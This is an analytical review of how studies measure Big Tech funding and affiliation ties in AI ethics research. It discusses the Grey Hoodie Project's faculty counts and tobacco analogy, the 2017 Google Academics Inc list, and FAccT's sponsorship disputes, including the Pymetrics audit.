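# Big Tech funding and affiliation in AI ethics and safety research: the bibliometric evidence

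## How company funding and affiliation are measured

Technology companies fund much of the research that evaluates their products. They employ some of the researchers, give grants and fellowships to others at universities, and sponsor the conferences they attend. AI ethics research covers the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI. AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable and to prevent serious harm from them, though studies define its scope differently. Since about 2020, several groups have examined whether company money changes which questions these researchers ask or how willing they are to criticise. They use bibliometric studies, which count and compare publications using their authors, affiliations, citations, acknowledgements or text.

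*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with tobacco companies. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry paid for research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that science was good, but most of the money went to work that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. This is an agenda effect, in which funding changes which questions scientists study, whatever they conclude. Abdalla and Abdalla think technology money can do the same without anyone intending it, because academics who need grants will shape their proposals to suit the people who award them.

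Colleagues who read early drafts of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper were not persuaded, because they thought peer review gave enough protection. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine had peer review too. They concede that their analogy with tobacco companies has weaknesses, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. Company staff have also published findings that were awkward for their employers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems, including Microsoft's.

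Company funding and affiliation can be counted from papers and CVs, which are public. Companies' motives are harder to establish. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because litigation forced the release of their internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had only leaks and press reports about technology companies, and they say they cannot prove intent.

### Kinds of company tie

A company tie is any recorded link between a researcher or paper and a company. The closest is current employment, where an author works for the company and lists it as an affiliation on the paper. A company may instead give the project a grant, which the authors should name in the funding acknowledgement. It can also fund a person through a PhD fellowship or faculty award, which may have ended years before the paper. The last kind is past employment, which Abdalla and Abdalla defined broadly to include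 internships, consulting and visiting researcher positions.

If these ties affect research, they probably do so in different ways. An employer can ask for changes to a paper, and Google did tell its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some topics, according to leaked documents. A funder chooses among proposals, so it can influence which questions are studied before any research begins. For a fellowship that ended ten years ago, the much weaker claim is that long and pleasant contact with a company's view of ethics makes a researcher more likely to adopt it. A single percentage that covers all these ties therefore combines rather different kinds of possible influence.

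Companies also support research with models, datasets, computing power and expertise, as Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) note in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. Access to data can matter more than money when a company holds the only copy. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists who study social media depend largely on the platforms for data and for experiments on real users. They study a neighbouring field, not AI ethics, but measure industry ties with unusual care. They also count earlier collaboration with a company's employees, which was the most common tie in their sample.

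Studies also differ in how old a tie can be and still count. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used each journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties from any point in a researcher's career.

Studies also differ in which companies they count as "Big Tech". Abdalla and Abdalla chose their list by discussion and a vote. They included Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI, and excluded Sony, Oracle, Cisco and Netflix, among others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted only four owners of social media platforms (Meta, X, Google and Microsoft). Gnewuch and Ruas use "Big Tech" in their title but count any funder that is neither public nor non-profit, which gave them 3,136 funder names. Comparing the three studies' percentages therefore means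 comparing different sets of companies.

### Choosing the papers

Studies usually have to choose their papers partly by what the databases hold. Gnewuch and Ruas wanted the two leading conferences in each of five fields of AI. Their copy of Scopus, a commercial index of publications, lacked three of the ten, including NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, so they substituted the next in rank. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found database coverage of two other big conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, so patchy that they downloaded all 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 and extracted the affiliations from the PDF files.

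Researchers studying AI ethics or safety papers must also decide which papers count. They can take everything from a specialist conference, search for keywords, or have people read and judge each paper. Abdalla and Abdalla used a keyword search followed by reading to select commentary articles from *Nature* and *Science*. They searched for "machine learning" together with fairness, bias, ethics, racist or disparity, which gave 68 pieces. Removing those by journalists left 51, and reading these left 17 that dealt with AI and its effects on society. None of the five terms refers to safety, so the search could easily have missed a commentary on losing control of an advanced system. Results from this sample therefore apply to fairness and ethics as defined by those terms. The test for professors was looser, requiring only one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and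 April 2020, so it included people for whom ethics was a sideline.

### Finding the ties

Affiliations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they still take work to classify. Yamauchi and Katsurai's PDFs yielded 25,581 different affiliation strings, since one university can appear under many spellings and with or without its postal address. A program matched most of these to a public register of research organisations, which labels each as a company, a school, a hospital and so on. Three automatic methods (a keyword list, the web addresses returned by a Google search, and a trained classifier) each classified the 3,173 unmatched strings as academic or industry. Four people then spent about 35 hours looking up the 1,842 institutions on which the methods disagreed. Of the register's labels, only "company" counted as industry, so a non-profit institute funded mainly by companies would count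 as academic.

Most studies call a paper company-linked if at least one author has a tie to a company. Our World in Data uses a stricter rule in *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, counting a system as a joint product of industry and academia only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A ten-author paper with one Google employee is company-linked under the usual rule but would not count as joint work under the stricter one.

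The usual rule has a quirk that is easy to overlook. Suppose each author has a one-in-ten chance of working for a company, independently of the others. A paper with *k* authors then has at least one company author with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 27% for three authors and 47% for six. The company-linked share can therefore rise simply because teams have grown. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, allow for this when they study papers with both university and company authors. If *a* is the overall share of academic authors and *i* the share of company authors, random mixing would give a team of *k* people both sorts with probability

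1 − [(1 − *a*)^*k* + (1 − *i*)^*k* − (1 − *a* − *i*)^*k*].

The bracket adds the chance that a team has no academic to the chance that it has no company author, then subtracts the chance that it has neither, which would otherwise be counted twice. The index is the actual share of mixed papers divided by this expected share, so 1 means that mixed papers are as common as chance would predict. The index was well below 1 in each of the large subfields examined.

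Affiliations record only present employment, so a professor with a large Google grant is counted as an academic with no company tie. Acknowledgements reveal some of this funding. Gnewuch and Ruas took 78,333 funder names that Scopus had extracted, mainly from acknowledgement sections. They sorted the frequent names by hand, merged variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research" into 216 company names, and then used a program to search the rare names for any of those 216. This method would miss a small company that funded few papers and resembled no name on the list, as well as any grant that researchers forgot or chose not to mention. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding on 11% of top-conference papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022, and they therefore treat these figures as lower bounds.

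CVs and personal web pages cover earlier fellowships and jobs, but only those that people choose to post. Abdalla and Abdalla coded each professor as yes, no or, if their website had too little information, unknown. They assumed that every published CV was complete. The unknowns can change a result considerably, as the figures for four computer science departments will show.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues provide a rare direct estimate of how much company funding the public record misses. For academics who had edited papers in their sample, they had both CVs and the public record of funding statements and award announcements. Only 14% of the years in which the CVs or other sources showed company funding were visible in that public record. The number of editors is small and the uncertainty wide (5% to 25%), but even at the top of that range, most funded years leave no public trace outside a CV.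 Unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats, consulting and unpublished collaborations may leave no public trace at all.

### Coding the text and checking the coders

Counting company ties shows only how common they are. Finding out whether company-linked papers say different things requires coding their topics, framing or conclusions. Topics are the easiest to code. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped papers that cite the same earlier works into five clusters and compared the share of company ties in each. Ties were over-represented in work on people sharing misinformation and scarce in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with company ties influencing which topics are studied, but does not establish it, and the method cannot detect whether two papers on the same topic reach different conclusions.

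Classifying a paper's framing and conclusions takes judgement, so in a careful study two people code the same papers separately and the study reports how often they agree. The raw agreement rate overstates their reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders each mark 10 papers in 100 as critical of a company, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Each coder called ten papers critical, but the other agreed on only five of them, which a figure of "90% agreement" alone would not show.

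Language models now do much of the coding in large samples, and researchers check their accuracy against human labels. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a model to read 56,800 conference papers. On a trial set of 400 papers, it matched the human label for affiliation 97.4% of the time, compared with the 83% it would have scored by answering "academic" every time. It did much worse on questions that need interpretation, such as whether a paper states its goal or its contribution, and the team dropped those questions. Maganur and Kejriwal's model reached 93% on affiliations in a check of 100 records. Models can therefore code affiliation at scale, but this doesn't guarantee that they can code willingness to criticise, which is much closer to the kind of question that Coakley and colleagues dropped.

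### One hundred papers, three answers

The definition of a company link can affect the result more than anything else in the study. In a hypothetical sample of 100 ethics papers, 20 have an author employed by a company. Another 15 have no such author but report a company grant, and 25 more have neither but include an author who once held a company fellowship. The company-linked share is 20% if only employment counts, 35% if grants also count, and 60% if past fellowships count too.

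The social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, with 295 articles, shows the same spread in real data:

| What counts as a tie | Invented sample | Social media articles |
|---|---|---|
| An author works for a company | 20% | 8% |
| Any tie that the paper itself shows | 35% | 20% |
| Any tie found in the paper or elsewhere | 60% | 49% |

They went on to add editors, and an estimate for anonymous reviewers, and reached 80%.

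The definition also determines which papers are in the comparison group. Under the narrowest rule, 80 papers in the invented sample count as independent, but half of them have a company grant or fellowship behind them. If such ties influence what people write, comparing the other 20 papers with these 80 will understate the difference, because half of the 80 are subject to the same influence. The widest rule removes those papers from the comparison group, leaving 40, but the company-linked group then mixes Google employees with people who had a Google fellowship as students.

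### Industry's share of AI research as a whole

The share of ethics or safety papers with company links means little unless it is compared with the share for all AI papers. If companies are linked to a third of all AI papers, their links to a third of ethics papers are no sign of special interest in ethics.

The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This standard historical figure comes from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy presents in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in the acknowledgements of 11% of 2020 papers at a different set of top conferences.

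The 38% figure for the conferences is now out of date. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author at five of them peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined notably by 2024. The acknowledgements also show a drop after 2020, as do Yamauchi and Katsurai's data on joint university–company papers. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies have moved some of their work to preprints and their own websites. If so, the decline in conference papers doesn't necessarily mean that companies are doing less research.

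Preprints partly support that reading. Maganur and Kejriwal classified papers in the AI section of the preprint server arXiv. For 2025 they counted 2,594 from companies alone, 7,441 from mixed teams and 18,335 from academic institutions, so 35% of the papers with a usable affiliation were company-linked. Another 16,462 had no usable affiliation, and including them in the total lowers the share to 22%. They checked 50 of these by hand and found that 38% were company-linked. Applying that rate to the rest raises the overall share to about 36%, plus or minus five points because the sample was small. The same calculation for 2021 gives 35%, so industry's share of these preprints held steady while the number of papers more than tripled.

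The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a much lower figure. It attributes 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 to industry worldwide, and about 24.5% in the United States, with unknown affiliations left out. It covers about 258,000 publications of all kinds, most of them from outside the leading conferences. Its sector shares add up to 100%, so a joint paper does not count in full for both sectors, and the share of papers with at least one company author must be the same or higher. Publication shares are also a poor guide to who builds the technology, since industry produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025.

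If 30% of ethics papers at a conference had a company author, that share would thus be well above the AI Index figure, a little below the preprint figure and clearly below the *Science* figure for 2020. The fair comparison is with other AI papers from the same venues and years, using the same rule for counting company ties. A study's own comparison group is a better baseline than any of these figures. Abdalla and Abdalla compared professors who had published on ethics with everyone in the same departments who worked on AI, because companies' general interest in AI could account for much of the money that reaches AI ethicists.

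## Funding of computer science faculty at four universities

Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in computer science at Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know how many academics rely on technology companies for money. They took the faculty lists of the computer science departments at two public universities, Toronto and Berkeley, and two private ones, MIT and Stanford. They excluded emeritus professors and anyone outside the research tenure track, which left 267 people.

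They searched each professor's website and CV for grants or awards from the fourteen companies on their Big Tech list, for company support during doctoral or postdoctoral training, and for past or present jobs at one of the companies. They used the department's page to identify who worked on AI, and counted a professor in the ethics group if he or she had at least one recent ethics paper. For 118 of the 267 professors (44%), the websites had too little information to determine whether the professor had received a grant or award.

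In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award to the professor, and "any tie" also includes training and employment. The true share must fall within the range in the last column if every "yes" and "no" is correct.

| Group and measure | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known records | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
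| AI faculty, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Ethics faculty, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All faculty, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI faculty, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Ethics faculty, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The 58% for ethics faculty is 19 of the 33 people with known records; another 16 have no known records. Abdalla and Abdalla also give the share of all professors, which is the low end of the possible range, but they don't give the high end.

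### What the missing records do to the percentages

Suppose a department has 100 professors and 60 of them have full CVs online. If 30 of those 60 have company funding, the reported share is 50%. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 40 have company funding, to 70%, if all of them do. In general, with *y* professors known to have funding, *n* known not to and *u* unknown, the true share lies between *y*/(*y* + *n* + *u*) and (*y* + *u*)/(*y* + *n* + *u*). The width of this range is the unknown fraction, *u*/(*y* + *n* + *u*).

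The true share is probably at neither extreme, but there is some reason to think that the shares calculated from known records are too high. A single mention of a Google award is enough to count a professor as funded, whereas counting one as unfunded requires a CV full enough for the absence of an award to be informative. A funded professor with a short web page can therefore be counted as funded, while an unfunded one with an equally short page is counted as unknown. In the invented department, suppose 20 of the 40 professors with short pages have funding and 5 of those 20 mention it. The count would then be 35 funded and 30 unfunded, giving a reported share of 54% when the true share is 50%.

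The assumption that published CVs are complete could instead produce an undercount, because a professor who left out a company grant could be counted as having none. The low ends of the ranges still hold as minimums, because they count only professors found to have company funding. The true shares could be above the high ends.

### Ethics faculty compared with other AI faculty

Abdalla and Abdalla write that the percentages rise when they limit the analysis to ethics faculty. They do rise compared with all computer scientists, but the share with direct funding was already 58% among AI faculty as a whole. Mohamed Abdalla was more exact in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), where he said the share goes up to 58% for AI and stays there for ethics. If all 49 ethics professors also belong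 to the AI group, 29 of the 50 other AI professors whose funding status is known had direct funding, which is also 58%. On this evidence, company grants reached people who wrote on AI ethics about as often as they reached anyone else in AI.

The wider measure does show a gap, 97% against 88%. Only one of the 33 ethics professors with a known record had no tie at all, whereas the rate for AI faculty would lead one to expect about four. With so few people this may be chance. Age could also matter, since professors who trained when company internships and fellowships were common had more opportunities to get one, and Abdalla and Abdalla compare the raw shares without adjusting for it. (Their school-by-school figures for AI faculty on this measure contain a copying error, in which the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those for ethics faculty. The totals match the headcounts elsewhere in the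 paper, so the error does not seem to have reached them.)

Google had directly funded 44 of the 77 professors, more than any other company. Microsoft had funded 25, Amazon 14, IBM and Facebook 13 each, and Nvidia 9. These counts total 118, so many professors had money from more than one company. The funded share ranged from 40% of known records at Berkeley to 61% at MIT. Abdalla and Abdalla call their list of companies deliberately conservative, because adding to it could only raise the shares. But a longer list would also raise them for the other AI faculty, so it would not necessarily make the ethicists look more dependent by comparison.

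The records contain no amounts or dates that would connect a grant to a paper, so a Microsoft award for database research twenty years ago would count the same as a current Google grant for work on fairness. The sample also includes only computer scientists at four wealthy, prominent departments. It does not cover law, philosophy or sociology, which produce much of the writing on AI ethics and where company grants may well be rarer.

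### Commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*

Abdalla and Abdalla also checked the 17 commentaries on AI and society that they had selected from *Nature* and *Science* for financial ties to the companies on the list. Ten (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie, including faculty awards and former consulting work. They describe the 17 as all the position papers "ever published" on the subject, but their keyword search covered only pieces after 2015.

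Each commentary changes the result by six percentage points. A commentary counts if even one author has a tie, so if every commentary had three authors, a 26% chance of a tie for each author would produce 59%. Unlike the faculty study, this one has no comparison group. Abdalla and Abdalla did not count ties among people who wrote other commentaries, such as those on AI in medicine, so there is no way to tell whether 59% is high for these journals.

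### Later use of the figures

Coverage of the study left out the denominators for its figures. WIRED's summary, which Slashdot reposted in *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech*, said 58% of faculty at the four universities had received company money. That figure applied only to ethics faculty. For faculty in general, it was 52% of those with known records, or 29% of all faculty. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, a *New Statesman* interview with Mohamed Abdalla, kept the restriction to ethics faculty but repeated the study's claim that 58% of them were "looking to Big Tech for money". The study's records cover whole careers, so they can't show whether faculty are looking for money now.

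Nobody appears to have repeated or extended the faculty count, so its figures still describe CVs from about 2020. In newer work, Gnewuch and Ruas count funded papers rather than professors, and the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago describes data on which AI scientists leave universities for companies, but not on grants. A repeat of the faculty count would probably find a different ethics group as well as different funding, since many more computer scientists have now written at least one paper on the social effects of AI.

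### The comparison with tobacco companies

Abdalla and Abdalla use these counts in a larger argument that compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. They imagine a conference where more than 10,000 health policy researchers discuss the harms of smoking, and tobacco companies pay for the event and for many of the speakers. Most people would distrust anything they heard there. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that machine learning already holds conferences of this kind. Every year from 2015, at least two of their fourteen companies sponsored NeurIPS at the highest level. Over five years, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who was, or had recently been, affiliated with a tech company. The exception was a workshop on AI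 in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla then look in technology for four benefits that tobacco companies gained from paying for research. One was a better public image. In 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration. The companies set up their research council as part of the same campaign, and in a 1990 trial in Mississippi jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with Google's announcement that it had released more than 75 papers on responsible AI in a year, and with Mark Zuckerberg's promise to Congress that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections.

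Tobacco companies' funding also gave them some power over universities. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The examples involving technology companies are milder and mostly concern sponsorship and positions on boards and faculties.

Tobacco companies influenced research questions by choosing which proposals to fund. Lawyers made the tobacco council's funding decisions more often than scientists did. They turned down any proposal that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and sought work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The faculty count is meant to show how many computer scientists depend on technology companies that could choose among proposals in a similar way.

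Finally, the money helped the companies find sympathetic academics. Through its Whitecoat Project, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The Grey Hoodie Project adapts that name because computer scientists are more likely to wear hoodies. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists a private foundation should fund. They also cite a law professor with indirect Google funding who criticised the antitrust case against Google and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which dropped the case. Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that this was a weak example, because Google may have funded the professor for opinions the professor already held.

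Abdalla and Abdalla meant their comparison with tobacco to provoke. They write that mentioning tobacco made early readers more willing to think critically about technology money. Another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams, before the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society accepted it for 2021.

#### Where the comparison is weak

The difference between tobacco and AI products matters both for research and morally. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, though their own scientists had already accepted that it does. AI ethics has no single factual question like that. Whether a hiring algorithm is fair depends partly on how one defines fairness, so a company with a preferred definition may be wrong or self-serving without hiding a known fact.

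The companies' aims are also more mixed. A technology company that pays for a doctorate may want to hire the student afterwards, and one that funds machine learning research can often use the results. Mohamed Abdalla accepted in the interview that companies fund fellowships partly for recruitment and publicity, not only for influence. Documents prove that the tobacco council's lawyers had a rule for rejecting proposals, but no equivalent rule for AI ethics grants has come to light. The closest example Williams mentions is a leaked Google plan to use "academic allies" against European competition proposals. That plan concerns lobbying and is not evidence of how Google awards research grants.

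Industry money is also common in computer science. If about half of all computer science professors with known records have had a company grant, we can infer little about a particular professor from their having one. Abdalla and Abdalla would reply that this is the problem, and I think they are partly right. A common practice can still have effects, but if everyone has company money, there is hardly anyone to compare them with. Mohamed Abdalla later told ITPro Today of a running joke that companies were hiring everyone, and said that they funded those who stayed behind, who were thus "in a way hired by them".

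The argument that academics adapt their proposals to their funders doesn't depend on the comparison with tobacco. In the interview, Mohamed Abdalla also said that people who rise high enough in a company to award grants tend to share its outlook, and they see more promise in proposals that start from the same assumptions. This is plausible, but the faculty count doesn't test it, because Abdalla and Abdalla never compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They say it "makes sense" that much fairness research looks for technical solutions, given who pays for it, but computer scientists might prefer such solutions whoever pays. The theory is also hard to refute as it stands, because Abdalla and Abdalla treat a company's support for a critic as a token gesture towards balance.

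They do not question the integrity of individual researchers, most of whom they consider skilled and well-intentioned, and they accept that a complete break between universities and companies may be neither possible nor desirable. They say the statistics demonstrate, at a minimum, a perceived conflict of interest. The counts support this much better than the much stronger claim in their abstract, that Big Tech "is actively distorting the academic landscape". They want every researcher to post a full funding history online, which would also have supplied most of the funding information they could not find.

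### The 2017 list of Google-funded papers

Indirect ties had already caused a dispute three years earlier. In July 2017 the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* listed 329 public policy papers, published since 2005, that Google had "in some way funded". The project, part of a Washington non-profit called the Campaign for Accountability, counted 179 of the papers as directly funded. The other 150 came from people who worked for, or were affiliated with, an organisation that received Google money.

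The current web version, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, describes how the group found the papers. Staff took the names of grant recipients from Google's own pages and searched for their later papers on subjects such as antitrust, copyright and privacy. They also searched for papers that thanked Google for support, and then for other papers by the same people. Every search therefore started from Google funding, and the group collected no comparable set of papers without it. The report states that the great majority of the papers supported Google's positions, and that papers on antitrust peaked in 2012, when regulators were investigating the company. Without a comparison set, readers cannot tell whether unfunded scholars were less favourable to Google, or whether they also wrote more about antitrust in 2012.

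The report also uses the wrong denominator when it states that authors failed to disclose even direct funding in 26% of cases. That figure is 85 of all 329 papers, but only 179 had direct funding. The correct share is 47%, so the error understated how often Google's grantees failed to disclose direct funding.

Listed academics objected mainly to the counting of indirect ties. Bridy and Perzanowski (2017), in *Academics on Google's payroll?*, wrote that neither had received money from Google. Bridy was listed because of an unpaid affiliation with a Stanford centre that Google supported. Perzanowski was listed because a co-author had worked at a law clinic that received money from a court settlement with Google. Others had held a small student fellowship years before the paper in question.

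The Tech Transparency Project answered these objections one by one in its *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed Bridy's papers and corrected several other entries, including one that attributed a 2011 paper to a 2014 fellowship. It kept Perzanowski's because the database named the co-author as the funded person. It still defended including indirect funding, arguing that companies could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying a university instead of a professor, and that money is fungible, so a gift to a centre frees other funds for people who receive none of the gift. These arguments are a reasonable case for recording indirect ties, but not for adding them to direct grants and calling the total Google-funded, although users of the database could filter them out.

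The law professor Paul Ohm had the opposite complaint, that the list left out Ohm's work even though Google supported the Georgetown centre Ohm helped to direct. The centre had no obvious public notice of the money. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, joked about feeling left out and not knowing a single computer scientist without Google funding. The group replied that it had excluded technical papers because its interest was Google's influence on policy.

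Google called the report "highly misleading" in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*. It objected that the list included work supported by any organisation that Google had joined or funded. It also said that it required grantees to disclose its funding and that many of the listed academics had criticised it heavily, and it gave three examples. But some of the evidence did not depend on the list. *The Wall Street Journal* had obtained thousands of pages of professors' emails through public-records requests. According to the Benton Institute's *Paying Professors*, which summarises the investigation, Google had paid stipends of $5,000 to $400,000, and some researchers had let the company suggest changes before publication. Emails like these can show influence on a particular paper, which a count of ties cannot, but they do not show how common such influence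 was.

Google also pointed out that the Campaign for Accountability would not name its own funders. *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) had already identified one, quoting an Oracle executive's statement that the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)". Oracle was in a copyright lawsuit with Google at the time. Microsoft denied contributing, and the group declined to identify anyone else. Oracle's funding may help explain why the list covered only Google, which would be an agenda effect, but it does not make any entry false. Academics could check the entries and get them corrected.

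With this episode in mind, Abdalla and Abdalla included a section on their own industry connections in the first version of their paper, posted in 2020. They wanted to prevent anyone from using those connections to discredit the work, as Google had done with the Campaign's funders. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, had relatives who had worked for large technology companies, and received some funding from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. Moustafa Abdalla had nothing to report.

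## Company ties at the FAccT conference

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the main meeting for researchers who study the social effects of computing systems. It belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, but lawyers, philosophers and social scientists also publish there. The conference began in 2018 and has grown quickly. In 2025 it received a record 812 submissions and accepted 218 (FAccT, 2025). Technology companies help fund the conference, and their staff sit on its committees and write some of its papers, many of which examine the companies' own products.

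This arrangement became publicly disputed when Google lost both leaders of its AI ethics team. Timnit Gebru left in late 2020, during a disagreement with managers over a paper on the dangers of large language models. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru described the departure as a firing that followed questions about the company's treatment of Black employees, while Google said Gebru had resigned. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that Mitchell had copied confidential files. A little over a week later, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that the executive committee did not think Google's sponsorship that year was in the conference's best interests. FAccT published the disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in 2021.

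In December 2021, a group of researchers wrote to FAccT's executive committee to complain that the conference did not require authors to disclose their funding. They also said it had accepted audits of companies' products that the companies had paid for and helped to write.

### Who pays for the conference and who runs it

The committee responded by commissioning a review, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which sets out the accounts for 2022. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's income, and 71% of the sponsorship money came from companies. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon gave $75,000 each, as did Luminate, a foundation. FAccT still took less company money than is usual in the field. Klaudia Jaźwińska had looked at 25 leading computer science conferences and found no non-profit or government agency among the ten largest sponsors.

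FAccT could almost have met its basic costs in 2022 without company sponsorship. The venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee cost $336,500. Registration fees brought in $187,000 and foundations gave $105,000, leaving a gap of $44,500. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the basic costs at $386,500, but the items they name add up to $50,000 less. The rest of the budget paid for catering, invited speakers, travel support and grants for under-represented scholars. Losing company sponsors would therefore hurt students and people from poorer countries most, unless another funder replaced the money.

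Company staff also help govern the conference. In 2023, 18 of the 72 members of the steering committee, which votes on contested sponsors, and two of the six members of the executive committee had company affiliations. Barocas and Hildebrandt describe these as ties to companies that often sponsor FAccT, but the 18 seem to include two people from start-ups that gave nothing in 2022. Microsoft had seven of the seats, more than any other company, although its $5,000 was the smallest contribution of any sponsor that year. Microsoft (2022) listed 17 accepted papers of its own at that year's conference and claimed nine steering committee members, including Cynthia Dwork, whom Barocas and Hildebrandt list only under Harvard.

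The steering committee voted in 2022 to turn down money from Google and Meta, but it accepted DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt admit that such votes may punish whichever company has been in the news, while similar companies are accepted. They also recommended that members not vote on their own employer or its direct competitors. This seems wise, because Microsoft's staff hold seven seats and could otherwise vote on an application from Google. Barocas works for Microsoft Research, which the review lists as a conflict of interest.

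### What Young, Katell and Krafft mean by corporate capture

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that FAccT gives technology companies a reputation for ethics while leaving little room for the people harmed by the companies' products. The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

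Young and colleagues build their argument around one case, and they count FAccT's sponsors and committee members. Companies were five of the eleven sponsors in 2019 and six of the eleven in 2021. At least nine steering committee members gave a technology company as their affiliation. The researchers did not sample FAccT papers or code them for affiliation or funding, so their paper is not a bibliometric study and reports no percentages.

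The argument is roughly that companies pay for the conference, their employees help organise it, and it publishes company-funded work alongside work that criticises companies. Outsiders take acceptance as a mark of quality for both, so critics who publish and review there add to the standing of the conference and of the company papers. Most papers look for faults in data or models, which a company can fix, and seldom address whether anyone should use the system at all. Young and colleagues attribute this narrow focus partly to conflicts of interest.

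#### The Pymetrics audit

A 2021 paper by Christo Wilson and others examined software that the company Pymetrics sells for screening job applicants. Applicants complete a series of tasks, and a model scores how closely they resemble the employer's successful staff. Wilson's team at Northeastern University found that the software met the "four-fifths" standard in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should pass.

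Pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The published version disclosed the funding and the limits on the work. Reviewers may not have known about either, because FAccT removes authors' names before review and did not then require submissions to include a funding statement.

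Young and colleagues concede that an independent team might have reached the same result, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This seems to me their best point, because it doesn't depend on anyone having behaved badly. If companies agree to audits and only the favourable ones reach a conference, its proceedings will make such products look fairer than they are, even when every published audit is correct.

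They also object to the four-fifths rule itself, the standard that the company chose for the audit. The rule covers only the groups that the law recognises, and a product can pass it while leaving workers with little means of challenging a rejection.

The evidence is weaker for Young and colleagues' claim that Pymetrics later used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, where it called its product "independently audited". The company post they cite dates from May 2020, the year before the conference. It shows that Pymetrics advertised the audit, which the company would presumably have done whether or not FAccT accepted the paper.

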